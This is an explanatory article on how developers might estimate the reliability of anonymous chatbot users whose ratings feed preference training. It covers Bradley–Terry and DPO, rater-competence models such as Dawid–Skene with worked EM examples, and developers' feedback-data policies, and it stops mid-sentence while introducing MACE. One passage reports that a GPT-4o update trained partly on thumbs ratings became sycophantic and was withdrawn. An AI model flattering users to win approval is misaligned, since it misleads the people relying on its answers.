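# Estimating the reliability of anonymous end users as alignment supervisors

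## User feedback as training data, and who gives it

Estimating the reliability of end users is a statistical problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI models to behave as people intend. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people send feedback on an answer, often with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and ChatGPT occasionally has users pick the better of two answers shown side by side. Developers can train on this feedback, so the users who give it supervise the model in a small way, shaping how it later answers everyone else. Some users rate answers carefully, some carelessly, and a few want to do damage. The developer seldom knows which users are reliable and has to infer it, largely from the ratings themselves.

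An end user is someone who uses a deployed model for their own purposes, without being hired or instructed to rate it. An annotator is someone a developer or contractor recruits to judge assigned items under instructions and quality checks. "Rater" covers both. Most methods for telling good raters from bad ones were developed for annotators, which makes them difficult to apply to end users.

### From a click to a training signal

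A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and then to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers add a further stage because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The developer uses a large collection of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.

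The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the labels. It makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference between the two scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 2.2 and answer B at 1.2, the difference is 1. Since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would pick A. Scores of 12.2 and 11.2 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

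Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. A label for A adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss (the quantity that training drives down), while a label for B adds −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The label for B also pulls on the scores about 2.7 times as hard, because it contradicts the current prediction. The stronger pull is sensible if the rater noticed something the reward model had missed, but it carries no information if the rater clicked without reading.

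The developer then uses the reward model to score answers the chatbot writes, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It divides an answer's probability under the chatbot being trained by its probability under the original copy, and the answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of that ratio. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the labels train the chatbot directly.

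A thumbs up applies to a single answer, so there is no pair to compare. One solution is a classifier that predicts the chance of a positive reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one from "Love Reactions", the hearts that users of its chatbot can leave on an answer. Meta took a million examples from real conversations and labelled each 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. A 0 seldom means dislike, since nearly always the user did nothing. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so Meta oversampled them until they made up a tenth of the data. In the next stage, the chatbot drafted four answers at a time and was trained towards the best-scoring one. The scores came from the heart classifier together with reward models for helpfulness and safety that Meta had trained on annotators' preferences.

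In their standard form, all of these losses are averages over labels that ignore who gave each label. As Liu and colleagues put it, the standard formula assumes that every rater shares one preference mechanism. In practice, raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and ignoring these differences can bias the scores. Because each label has equal weight, a person who rates five hundred answers also counts five hundred times as much as a person who rates one, regardless of how good their ratings are.

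### How end users differ from annotators

Developers can deal with much of this before training starts by giving annotators better instructions or dismissing those who fail checks. End users give feedback under almost entirely different conditions.

| | Annotator | End user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer assigns it | The user writes it |
| Others judging the same item | Often several | Almost never any |
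| Instructions | Written guidelines | None |
| Checks | Test questions, repeated items | None |
| Decision to rate | Part of the job | Optional, and rare |
| Account | Tied to a contract or payment | Easy to abandon and replace |

The second row causes the most trouble for a statistician. Even two people who type the same question will usually get different answers, because the model samples its wording at random, so they have no shared item to compare them on. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that the usual quality controls fail for similar reasons, since a platform does not control what its users ask and cannot require them to label anything twice. This may slightly overstate the limits, because a platform could insert an occasional test item, though that would interrupt people who came for something else. The platform also controls the answers, though not the prompts,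 so it has more room to experiment than the table suggests.

Because users choose when to rate, a developer who collects hearts samples particular moods and topics as well as particular people. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often leave one to end a conversation warmly.

### What "anonymous" means

An anonymous rating may reach the training team with only the conversation attached. It may instead come from a signed-out visitor, whose ratings can be linked within one session but mostly not across sessions. Or it may come from an account, which acts as a lasting pseudonym. The company may have the account holder's name and payment card on file, but the people who work with the ratings see only a code that stays the same from month to month. In all three cases the developer does not know how competent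 the rater is, and only an account gives it much chance of finding out.

Suppose a careful user picks the answer an expert would pick 70% of the time, and a careless one flips a coin. Even if the developer could check every choice against an expert's, one match would favour "careful" over "careless" by only 0.7 to 0.5, or 1.4 to 1. Thirty-five matches in fifty choices would favour it by about 61 to 1, but the developer can combine the choices this way only if it knows they came from the same person.

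At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, an average user would need to receive fifty thousand messages to leave fifty hearts. Thumbs and side-by-side choices may be more frequent, and some people rate far more than others, but many accounts will never build up a history long enough to be worth analysing.

Linking a user's ratings also reduces their privacy. Developers commonly store the conversation along with the rating, so a linked history of fifty ratings includes fifty conversations, on subjects such as health, work or marriage, and is easier to trace to a person than any single conversation. A user with a bad record can also escape it by opening a new account, and reliability estimates are weakest for new accounts because they have no rating history.

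### What developers collect and keep

The large developers' documents show that user ratings can be used in training, and that these ratings are often disconnected from the person who gave them at some point in the process.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company reserves the right to train on the entire conversation behind a thumbs up or down, even when the user has opted out of training in general. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects names, contact details, IP addresses and device identifiers, logs when a user submits feedback on an answer, and uses cookies to carry preferences across sessions for people who are not logged in. Deleting a chat may not remove it from training data if OpenAI has already de-identified the content and disassociated it from the account. A rating is therefore linked to a person when it is submitted,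 but that link may be gone before the rating is used for training.

OpenAI is known to have trained at least one model on users' thumbs ratings. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days, used thumbs up and thumbs down as an additional reward signal. OpenAI also looked at thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices when it tested candidate models on a small share of users. Ratings can therefore influence both how a model is trained and whether it is released.

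Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. In its consumer article *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic commits to de-linking feedback from the user ID before using it and to not combining it with the user's other conversations. Read literally, these commitments would make it hard to build a per-user history. An article of the same title for business customers makes the same commitments. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but clicking a thumbs button can override that for the rated chat. An organisation's owner can turn the rating buttons off.

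How Google handles feedback depends on a setting called Keep activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). When the setting is on, Google saves feedback with the other activity in the user's account, for 18 months by default. When it is off, Google doesn't train on chats unless the user sends feedback, in which case it may also collect the last 24 hours of chats as context. Once its staff have reviewed feedback, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. For signed-out visitors, Google processes details such as IP address and browser type without linking them to an account.

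Meta evidently could link people's ratings to their later visits, at least for research, because Han and colleagues used a regression to test whether people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But each training example for the heart classifier contained only the conversation, the answer and the reaction, and the paper doesn't describe any weighting by user.

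European law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, but these add little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company trains on interactions from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, but does not mention ratings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names thumbs and feedback buttons as a source. Neither gives quantities. In its scorecard *GPAI Training Transparency*, the research group AIAL grades both documents D+ for usefulness, which seems fair. Developers still have not disclosed how many ratings an average account leaves or how much of the preference data comes from end users.

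A developer who wanted per-user weights could compute them while ratings are still linked to users, attach a weight to each rating and then delete the identifiers. This keeps identities out of the training data, but some privacy is still lost because someone has to assemble each user's history first. It would also require different promises from the ones Anthropic makes today.

### Why use end users at all

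The best argument for end users is that they know what they wanted. Cai and Li observe that prompts increasingly cover subjects that hired annotators don't know, while the person who asked often does. A tax accountant asking about a depreciation rule, or a programmer about to run the code, can judge the answer in ways a generalist annotator cannot. Annotators also follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what the public cares about.

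The other argument for user feedback is its volume. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting a hundred thousand hearts takes about a hundred million messages, which Meta had. The hearts also carried a real signal. Across ten versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the classifier's average score and the change in hearts that live users left. Training on the classifier then raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% at a low weight and 28% at a higher one, though the users were not filtered for competence. But hearts were both the training target and the measure of success, and helpfulness fell by 4% and 16% respectively, as scored by the reward model built on annotators' preferences. That drop could count against the users or against the annotators, depending on what the developer was trying to achieve.

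However, user feedback lacks quality control. Nobody pays end users to be consistent or checks whether they read both answers, and Cai and Li consider expert review impractical because every prompt and answer is new. Han and colleagues report that user feedback is occasionally adversarial, and they left the adversarial examples in. Users may also know what they wanted without knowing whether they got it. Han and colleagues' classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. This may reflect the classifier's limits as much as the users', but it is a reason for caution in treating a heart as a sign that an answer is true.

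Pure carelessness does less harm than one might expect if it is spread evenly. In the earlier pair, 73% of attentive raters prefer A. If 30% of all labels are coin flips, the observed share falls to 66%, and the score difference that fits it shrinks from 1 to 0.67. A still beats B, but the reward model becomes less decisive, which a developer with enough data can tolerate. Clustered errors are more dangerous because more data of the same kind does not remove them. They arise when mostly careless people rate certain prompts, when hostile accounts run a campaign, or when nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

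Crowdsourcing researchers have estimated the competence of unknown raters for decades. The best-known tool, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, compares several people's judgements of the same items, so it doesn't need to know the correct answers. But end users rarely judge the same item, many rate only a handful of answers, and they can abandon an account that has a bad record. Can a developer still tell whose ratings deserve more weight, and would using those weights in training improve the model?

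## Choosing what a reliability score should measure

Reliability is how far a rater's judgements track a stated target. The target might be what an expert would say, what the developer's own policy requires or what most users would like. "How far" has at least five meanings in the research literature, and the same rater can score well on some and badly on others. A developer has to settle both the target and the meaning of "how far" before choosing a statistical model, because every model has a meaning of reliability built into its formula and will produce a number whether or not that meaning suits the purpose.

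### Five meanings of reliability

Nadia, an imaginary user, is a doctor who reads every answer carefully. She knows medicine well but knows little about code, and she rates as many answers about code as about medicine. We assume for now that experts could sort all these answers into good and bad, and that half are good.

The simplest score is the probability that a label is correct:

p = P(label = truth)

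Nadia judges 88% of medical answers and 55% of code answers correctly, so her overall p is 72%. That figure depends on what she asks about. It would be 81% if four-fifths of her ratings were medical and 62% if four-fifths were about code, even though her skill at each stayed the same.

A table of error rates splits the same information by the true class:

π(k, l) = P(label is l, given that the truth is k)

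The Dawid–Skene model uses this form. Suppose Nadia gives a thumbs up to 90% of good answers in both subjects. She gives a thumbs down to 86% of bad medical answers but only 20% of bad code, because most code looks fine to her. Across both subjects, she catches 53% of bad answers. Her thumbs down raises the chance that an answer is bad from 50% to 84%, but her thumbs up raises the chance that it is good from 50% to only 66%. A developer who knew only her p would give both ratings the same weight.

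Attentiveness, written η (eta), is the degree to which a user chooses deliberately instead of at random. If q is the chance that she would pick answer A after reading both answers, then:

P(she picks A) = η·q + (1 − η)/2

Nadia always reads, so her η is 1 in both code and medicine. A developer can try to estimate η by pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's, but many models of raters, including the widely used MACE from 2013, don't separate effort from skill. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that MACE assumes a rater who isn't "spamming" gives the correct label. If spam means random clicking, a model with that assumption would interpret Nadia's 55% in code as random clicking 90% of the time.

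Sensitivity to quality differences, written β (beta), adds one parameter to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s(A) − s(B))))

A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better answer. A β of 1 gives the standard formula. If the two answers are one unit apart in quality, Nadia's 88% and 55% correspond to a β of 2.0 in medicine and 0.2 in code. A model that allows her only one β would estimate it at 0.92, close to the standard value of 1. It would therefore treat her as an ordinary rater and give her ratings too little weight in medicine and too much in code.

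Low β and low η can't be distinguished when every pair has the same quality gap, but they can when the gap varies. If one program is ten units better than the other, a user with a β of 0.2 picks it 88% of the time. A user who reads only a tenth of the pairs and guesses on the rest picks it at most 55% of the time, however bad the alternative is.

Competence by subject means keeping a separate score for each rater j and subject k, usually a separate β:

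P(rater j prefers A to B in subject k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(j,k)·(s(A) − s(B))))

This describes Nadia best, but it needs far more data. Fifty ratings spread over 22 topics leave about two per topic.

| Nadia's score | Medicine | Code | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a label is correct | 88% | 55% | 72% |
| Good answers she marks up | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad answers she marks down | 86% | 20% | 53% |
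| Attentiveness (η) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (β) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

### Choosing among raters of different skill

Much of the research on β concerns systems that can choose which rater to query. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early example, in which a rater's β varies with the question. It used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four synthetic raters, each reliable in a different region of the task, compared pairs of short segments of behaviour. The average final reward was 396 for the pole and 259 for walking when raters were chosen at random, and 756 and 890 when the system always queried the rater with the highest β for the question.

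The walking result is clear, but the pole result is less certain because the standard deviation over five runs was above 300 for both methods. In both tasks the experimenters gave the selection rule the true β values, so the gains show how much it helps to know who the experts are. They don't show that anyone could identify the experts from the ratings, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe their preliminary attempts to do so as challenging.

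Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a noisier rater can be more informative than one with a higher β. A perfect rater always picks A, whether it is slightly or vastly better than B. A rater with a β of 1 picks A 62% of the time when the gap is half a unit and 88% of the time when it is two units, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. In a simulated restaurant task with 21 raters, a learner that asked whichever rater it expected to be most informative did better than one that always asked the rater with the highest β. The first learner tended to start with high-β raters to learn which option was better, then moved to noisier ones to learn by how much. This method requires the learner to know each rater's β in advance, and a developer doesn't know it for an anonymous user.

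*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to estimate a rater's β. If several raters each judge the same pair many times, and P is how often a rater picks the better item, then ln(P / (1 − P)) is proportional to that rater's β. In simulation, this method recovered two β values with a mean squared error of 0.061, after rescaling so that the larger was 1. Different end users almost never judge the same pair even once, so they don't supply the repeated judgments the method needs.

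Freedman and colleagues also assume that all raters share one underlying set of values and differ only in how noisily they express it. Their second case study fits this assumption unusually well because its "teachers" are three kinds of COVID-19 test, from a symptom survey to a laboratory PCR test, which all measure whether a patient is infected. It is much less clear that two people rating a chatbot's advice are measuring the same thing.

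*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) has the fullest treatment of subject expertise, giving each rater a separate β for each subject. In a simulation with 20 raters and five subjects, selecting both raters and conversations at random left an average error of 3.30 in the estimated reward parameters. Choosing only the raters well cut the error to 2.16. Choosing only the conversations well helped more, cutting it to 1.48, and choosing both well cut it to 1.25.

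Liu and colleagues then built 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each combination. Choosing the rater group well, while still picking conversations at random, raised the reward model's accuracy on an easy chat test from 79% to 83%. On six coding tests, it did about as well as random choice. To set the scale, the method fixes every group's β at 1 in the first topic, although fixing a single value would have been enough. The β estimates therefore rest on the strong assumption that all groups are equally good at that topic.

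None of this work estimated β for individual people from their real ratings and showed that doing so helped. A chatbot's developer also can't choose who rates an answer, since users rate their own conversations. But the developer can still use the formula and let β determine how much each label should count.

### Disagreement that is not error

All of these models treat a departure from the shared quality score as noise. Suppose that Nadia likes a blunt prognosis while most users prefer a gentle one. If bluntness decides her choice in a fifth of her medical pairs, and she always goes against the majority on those, her score for medicine falls from 88% to 70%, even though she is as careful and knowledgeable as before. A model built on β would lower her β from 2.0 to 0.87. In a model that attributes her errors to inattention, the estimated share of her clicks that are random would rise from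 24% to 59%.

Whether this is a flaw depends on whether she has a true preference to depart from. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes standard practice, identifies three assumptions behind it: each person has a preference about an answer, the rating task captures it, and combining many raters recovers the true signal. There is a reasonable case for working this way. Random errors average out, and the developer can add parameters to account for some raters being noisier than others. A developer also has to ship a model that behaves in some definite way, which is easier with one target than with thousands.

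The opposing view is that raters legitimately differ on many questions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers who classified television programmes by violence. The researchers worked hard to get their annotators to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators were reliable in that they agreed with one another, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

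Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes what a reliability score should measure depend on the role that raters play. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for. A good rater then matches the developer, who can overrule the rater at will. Raters may instead supply evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, expertise matters and agreement between raters is a sensible check. If it is about what the public thinks, agreement is the wrong check, because a divided public should produce divided labels. Finally, raters may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the people the model affects, somewhat like a jury. The score should then measure whether the group is representative, which no individual's accuracy score can do.

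End users select themselves, so they represent the public poorly, but they can say whether an answer met their own need. Nadia's taste for bluntness helps determine whether an answer met hers, so it should not count as an error in her rating.

### Raters with no stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and that they often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no real preference and 14 to preferences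 constructed on the spot. These shares don't show how common such labels are overall, because all 44 cases were selected for inconsistency.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of frequency. People rated how harmful prompts were, and when two prompts said the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. However, this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

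The less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average score by only about 6.5 points, half the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering.

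Filtering for consistency can change how strict a model is about safety, but it can't show which level of strictness is right, because someone who marks every prompt as harmful is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these raters' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. If that is right, η won't capture them, and consistency is arguably a sixth meaning of reliability. Measuring it would require showing users the same answer twice, which seldom happens in ordinary use.

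### What reliability filters remove

Any filter that scores raters by agreement risks rejecting people with unusual views. *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017), which presents one such model for emotional responses to images, acknowledges that the model might classify a small group with a consistent view of its own as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues measured how often something like this happens with real raters. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two had kept known spammers' labels and had several people answer each question. In one, 123 raters judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their working conditions, with 40 marked as spammers. The researchers scored everyone with MACE and two agreement-based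 methods, then removed the lowest scorers a few at a time.

On the survey, none of the filters classified people more accurately than labeling nobody a spammer would have. On the safety data, MACE and one of the agreement methods did slightly better than that baseline, with the best results when they removed 2–4% of raters. When they removed more than about 5%, all the methods pushed the average labels further from those of the genuine raters, because they were removing people who disagreed. Most spammers looked statistically like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer can score well on agreement, because they match the majority fairly often.

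The result comes from only two datasets, and their creators may sometimes have mislabeled people as spammers or missed real ones. Still, the data come from real people, and the result is evidence against aggressive filtering on questions of opinion.

Simulations show how the same thing can happen to a whole group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five labels on each of 500 items. With five raters drawn at random, the minority outnumbers the majority on only about 6% of items. As the two groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG, which infers a separate true label for each group, recovered most of these labels. Its competence scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared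 with 0.58 for MACE. The difference was about the same in both groups, so ignoring the divide made the scores of majority raters less accurate too.

NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input, which a developer won't have for anonymous users. Ivey and colleagues suggest inferring groups from behaviour instead, but using people's ratings both to group them and to judge them requires care.

There is less evidence about demographic groups. Freedman and colleagues warn that β could vary with education, seniority or cultural background, which could lead a system to ignore some groups, but they didn't test this. Fleisig and colleagues measured the loss of minority opinions rather than minority groups, and nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for speakers of minority dialects. Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues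 found, which is mildly reassuring. Scoring people on their own consistency may therefore be fairer than scoring them on their agreement with others.

### Where a single target is defensible

Respect for disagreement can go too far, because some labels are plainly careless. Kraus and Kroll make this point against researchers who would keep every label on subjective tasks. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) includes a small test of it, in which junior and expert raters judged research pitches with known outcomes. Dropping junior raters who averaged under a minute per pitch raised the group's mean accuracy from 25.3% to 31.7%, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.066). The same cut-off did not help the experts, whose majority-vote accuracy went from 41.6% to 39.7% on a smaller set of pitches. Speed may suggest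 carelessness in a novice, but an expert like Nadia may be fast because she is fluent.

Careless raters can be screened out without using disagreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents a dataset designed to preserve diverse opinions about harmful images. It used five completely harmless images as attention checks, flagged suspicious behaviour such as spending under 10 to 15 seconds on an item, and had the flagged raters reviewed by hand. Most of this would be harder with end users, but a platform can at least record how long an answer was on screen before the user rated it.

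A single target is easiest to defend when the answer can be observed. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale that runs from counting how often a name appears in a document, through judgements with clear guidelines but some ambiguity, to questions that draw on a person's own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement about the remark is therefore information about the raters' beliefs, whereas disagreement about the count means someone made an error. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the single-target model when raters understand the question in the same way and have stable views on it that the rating task doesn't distort. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions.

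This suggests that developers should score users differently on different kinds of prompt. Whether code runs or a stated drug dose is correct has one answer, so the right measure is accuracy or β by subject, and Nadia's ratings should carry a lot of weight on doses and little on code. For tone, political balance or how blunt a prognosis should be, it is defensible to score users on attentiveness but not on agreement.

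Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions along these lines, which a developer can do by asking annotators a question about each. An end user's thumbs up combines these dimensions into one rating. When Nadia approves of a medical answer, she may be confirming the dose, showing that she likes the blunt tone, or both, and the developer has to guess which before deciding how much weight to give her rating.

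## Estimating competence when several people judge the same item

Suppose a developer has chosen a target with one right answer, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, but doesn't have the answers. Crowdsourcing researchers handle this with redundancy, having several raters judge each item. End users rarely judge the same item, but crowdsourcing methods show what a reliability estimate can achieve with suitable data.

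The standard model is Dawid–Skene. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented it as a way to estimate observers' error rates in patient records.

### Combining raters of known accuracy

In an easier version of the problem, the developer already knows how accurate each rater is. Three raters judge one answer. A rater who is right 90% of the time calls it good, and two who are each right 60% of the time call it bad. Half of all answers are good, and the raters err independently.

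If the answer is good, the chance of seeing these three ratings is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The ratings are therefore four times as likely if the answer is good, so the developer should assign a probability of 0.8 to the lone rater being right, even though a majority vote would have labelled the answer bad.

The same reasoning works for any number of raters. A rater with accuracy p who says "good" multiplies the odds that the answer is good by p/(1 − p), and one who says "bad" divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is:

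w = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, and 0.6 gives 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, which makes them as useful as the 90% rater once the developer reverses their votes. Using accuracy itself as the weight would wrongly let two of the weaker raters outvote the stronger one, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9.

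When good and bad answers are not equally common, the developer adds the log-odds of the two classes to the total. Nitzan and Paroush described this optimal rule in 1981. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out when a plain majority vote does just as well. If all raters are equally accurate, and equally good with both classes, the majority is optimal as long as the rarer class's share of items is larger than the raters' error rate. If raters are right 70% of the time, the rarer class must make up more than 30% of items.

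Below that threshold, a narrow majority for the rare class is weak evidence. If 20% of answers are bad, an answer voted "bad" by two to one has a 37% chance of being bad. In a simulation of this case, Purificato and colleagues found that majority vote was right 78.6% of the time and the optimal rule 84.1%.

### Learning accuracy from agreement

In practice nobody tells the developer that one rater is right 90% of the time. But accurate raters agree with other people more often, and this gives them away. In the example, the strong rater agrees with a weak one when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. The two weak raters agree with each other only 52% of the time. For any two raters whose errors are independent and equally common in both classes:

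2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The left side is 0.16 for each pair that includes the strong rater and 0.04 for the weak pair. Multiplying the two 0.16s and dividing by 0.04 gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for the strong rater, so p is 0.9. With three raters and many shared items, the developer can recover all three accuracies without an answer key. However, p = 0.1 also solves the equation, so the developer has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

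The Dawid–Skene model extends this idea to any number of raters and labels, and to data in which each rater has judged only some of the items. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates that depend only on that label. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, so one rater's mistake on an item doesn't change the probability that another rater will get it wrong.

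Let f(k) be the share of items whose true label is k, and let πⱼ(k, l) be the chance that rater j gives label l when the truth is k. Rater j's label for item i is lᵢⱼ. The likelihood, meaning the probability the model gives to all the observed ratings, is:

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ f(k) · ∏ⱼ πⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ)

For each possible true label of an item, the formula multiplies that label's share by the chance of each rating the item received. It adds these products across labels, then multiplies the sums across items. The developer wants the error rates and shares that make L as large as possible, but they are hard to solve for directly because the sum is over unknown labels.

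Expectation-maximization (EM) solves it by alternating between two easier problems. In the expectation step, the algorithm treats the current error rates as correct and computes the probability that item i has the true label k:

T(i, k) = f(k) · ∏ⱼ πⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ) / Σₘ f(m) · ∏ⱼ πⱼ(m, lᵢⱼ)

This is the weighted vote from the previous section, with a separate weight for each label a rater can give. In the maximization step, the algorithm treats those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the error rates by counting, with each item counted in proportion to its probability:

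πⱼ(k, l) = (sum of T(i, k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of T(i, k) over all items that j labelled)

The new f(k) is the average of T(i, k) over all items. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, though the process can stop at a local maximum. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" way to reach the estimates.

### Two rounds by hand

Five imaginary raters each judge the same six answers. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each rater is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and that good and bad answers are equally common. The last two columns show the probability that the answer is good after each round of EM.

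| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dina | Eli | Majority | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | bad | good | good | good | 98% | 99.6% |
| 2 | good | good | good | bad | good | good | 98% | 99.6% |
| 3 | bad | bad | good | bad | good | bad | 7% | 0.6% |
| 4 | good | good | good | bad | good | good | 98% | 99.6% |
| 5 | bad | bad | bad | bad | good | bad | 2% | 0.4% |
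| 6 | bad | bad | good | good | good | good | 24% | 0.8% |

The algorithm needs a starting guess for the true labels, usually the majority vote. Ana and Ben each match the majority on five of six answers, which gives each of them an accuracy p of 83% and odds p/(1 − p) of 5. Cleo, Dina and Eli each match it on four of six, which gives each of them an accuracy of 67% and odds of 2.

The algorithm now uses these odds to update the labels. On answer 6, Ana's and Ben's votes for "bad" multiply to 5 × 5 = 25, and the other three votes for "good" multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds are 25 to 8 that the answer is bad, which leaves a 24% chance that it is good, so the algorithm overturns the majority. On answer 1, the odds for "good" are 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 to 2, or 50 to 1.

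In the second round, the algorithm uses these probabilities to re-estimate everyone's accuracy. Ana's expected number of correct ratings is 0.98 on each of answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.93 on answer 3 and 0.76 on answer 6. These add up to 5.6 out of 6, so her estimated accuracy rises to 93%, and so does Ben's. Cleo and Eli fall to 55% and Dina to 53% because, by these probabilities, they probably got answer 6 wrong. With these new accuracies, the chance that answer 6 is good drops to 0.8%.

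Further rounds push the estimates for Ana and Ben to 100% and those for the other three to exactly 50%. Six answers per person are too few to justify so much confidence. If all five people had clicked at random, some pair would have agreed on all six answers about 15% of the time, and the algorithm could easily have rated that pair as experts.

A mirror-image solution, in which every label is reversed and everyone is usually wrong, also fits the ratings just as well. Starting the estimation from the majority vote normally avoids it. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule it out by requiring that a rater be at least as likely to say "good" about a good item as about a bad one. This requirement also assumes that no individual rater is a saboteur, so a developer who expects some would have to relax it.

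### What GLAD, MACE and shared priors add

The Dawid–Skene model ignores differences in difficulty between items. When some items are harder than others, raters tend to make mistakes on the same ones, so their errors are not independent. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter use data from five dentists who each checked the same thousands of X-rays for early tooth decay. The dentists agreed surprisingly little, especially on X-rays that at least one of them had marked as decayed.

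GLAD, a 2009 model, gives each item an ease dᵢ, which is always positive, alongside each rater's ability θⱼ:

P(rater j is correct on item i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θⱼ·dᵢ))

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when an item's ease is 1 and 60% of the time when it is 0.2. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's score only slightly. Even the hardest item can only bring a competent rater down to chance, so GLAD can't represent trick questions that most people get wrong. The classic models of exam questions allow for these by subtracting difficulty from ability.

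MACE, the 2013 model mentioned earlier, describes each rating as a two-stage process. With probability cⱼ, rater j gives the true label. Otherwise the rater "spams" by drawing a label from a personal habit, such as nearly always clicking thumbs up:

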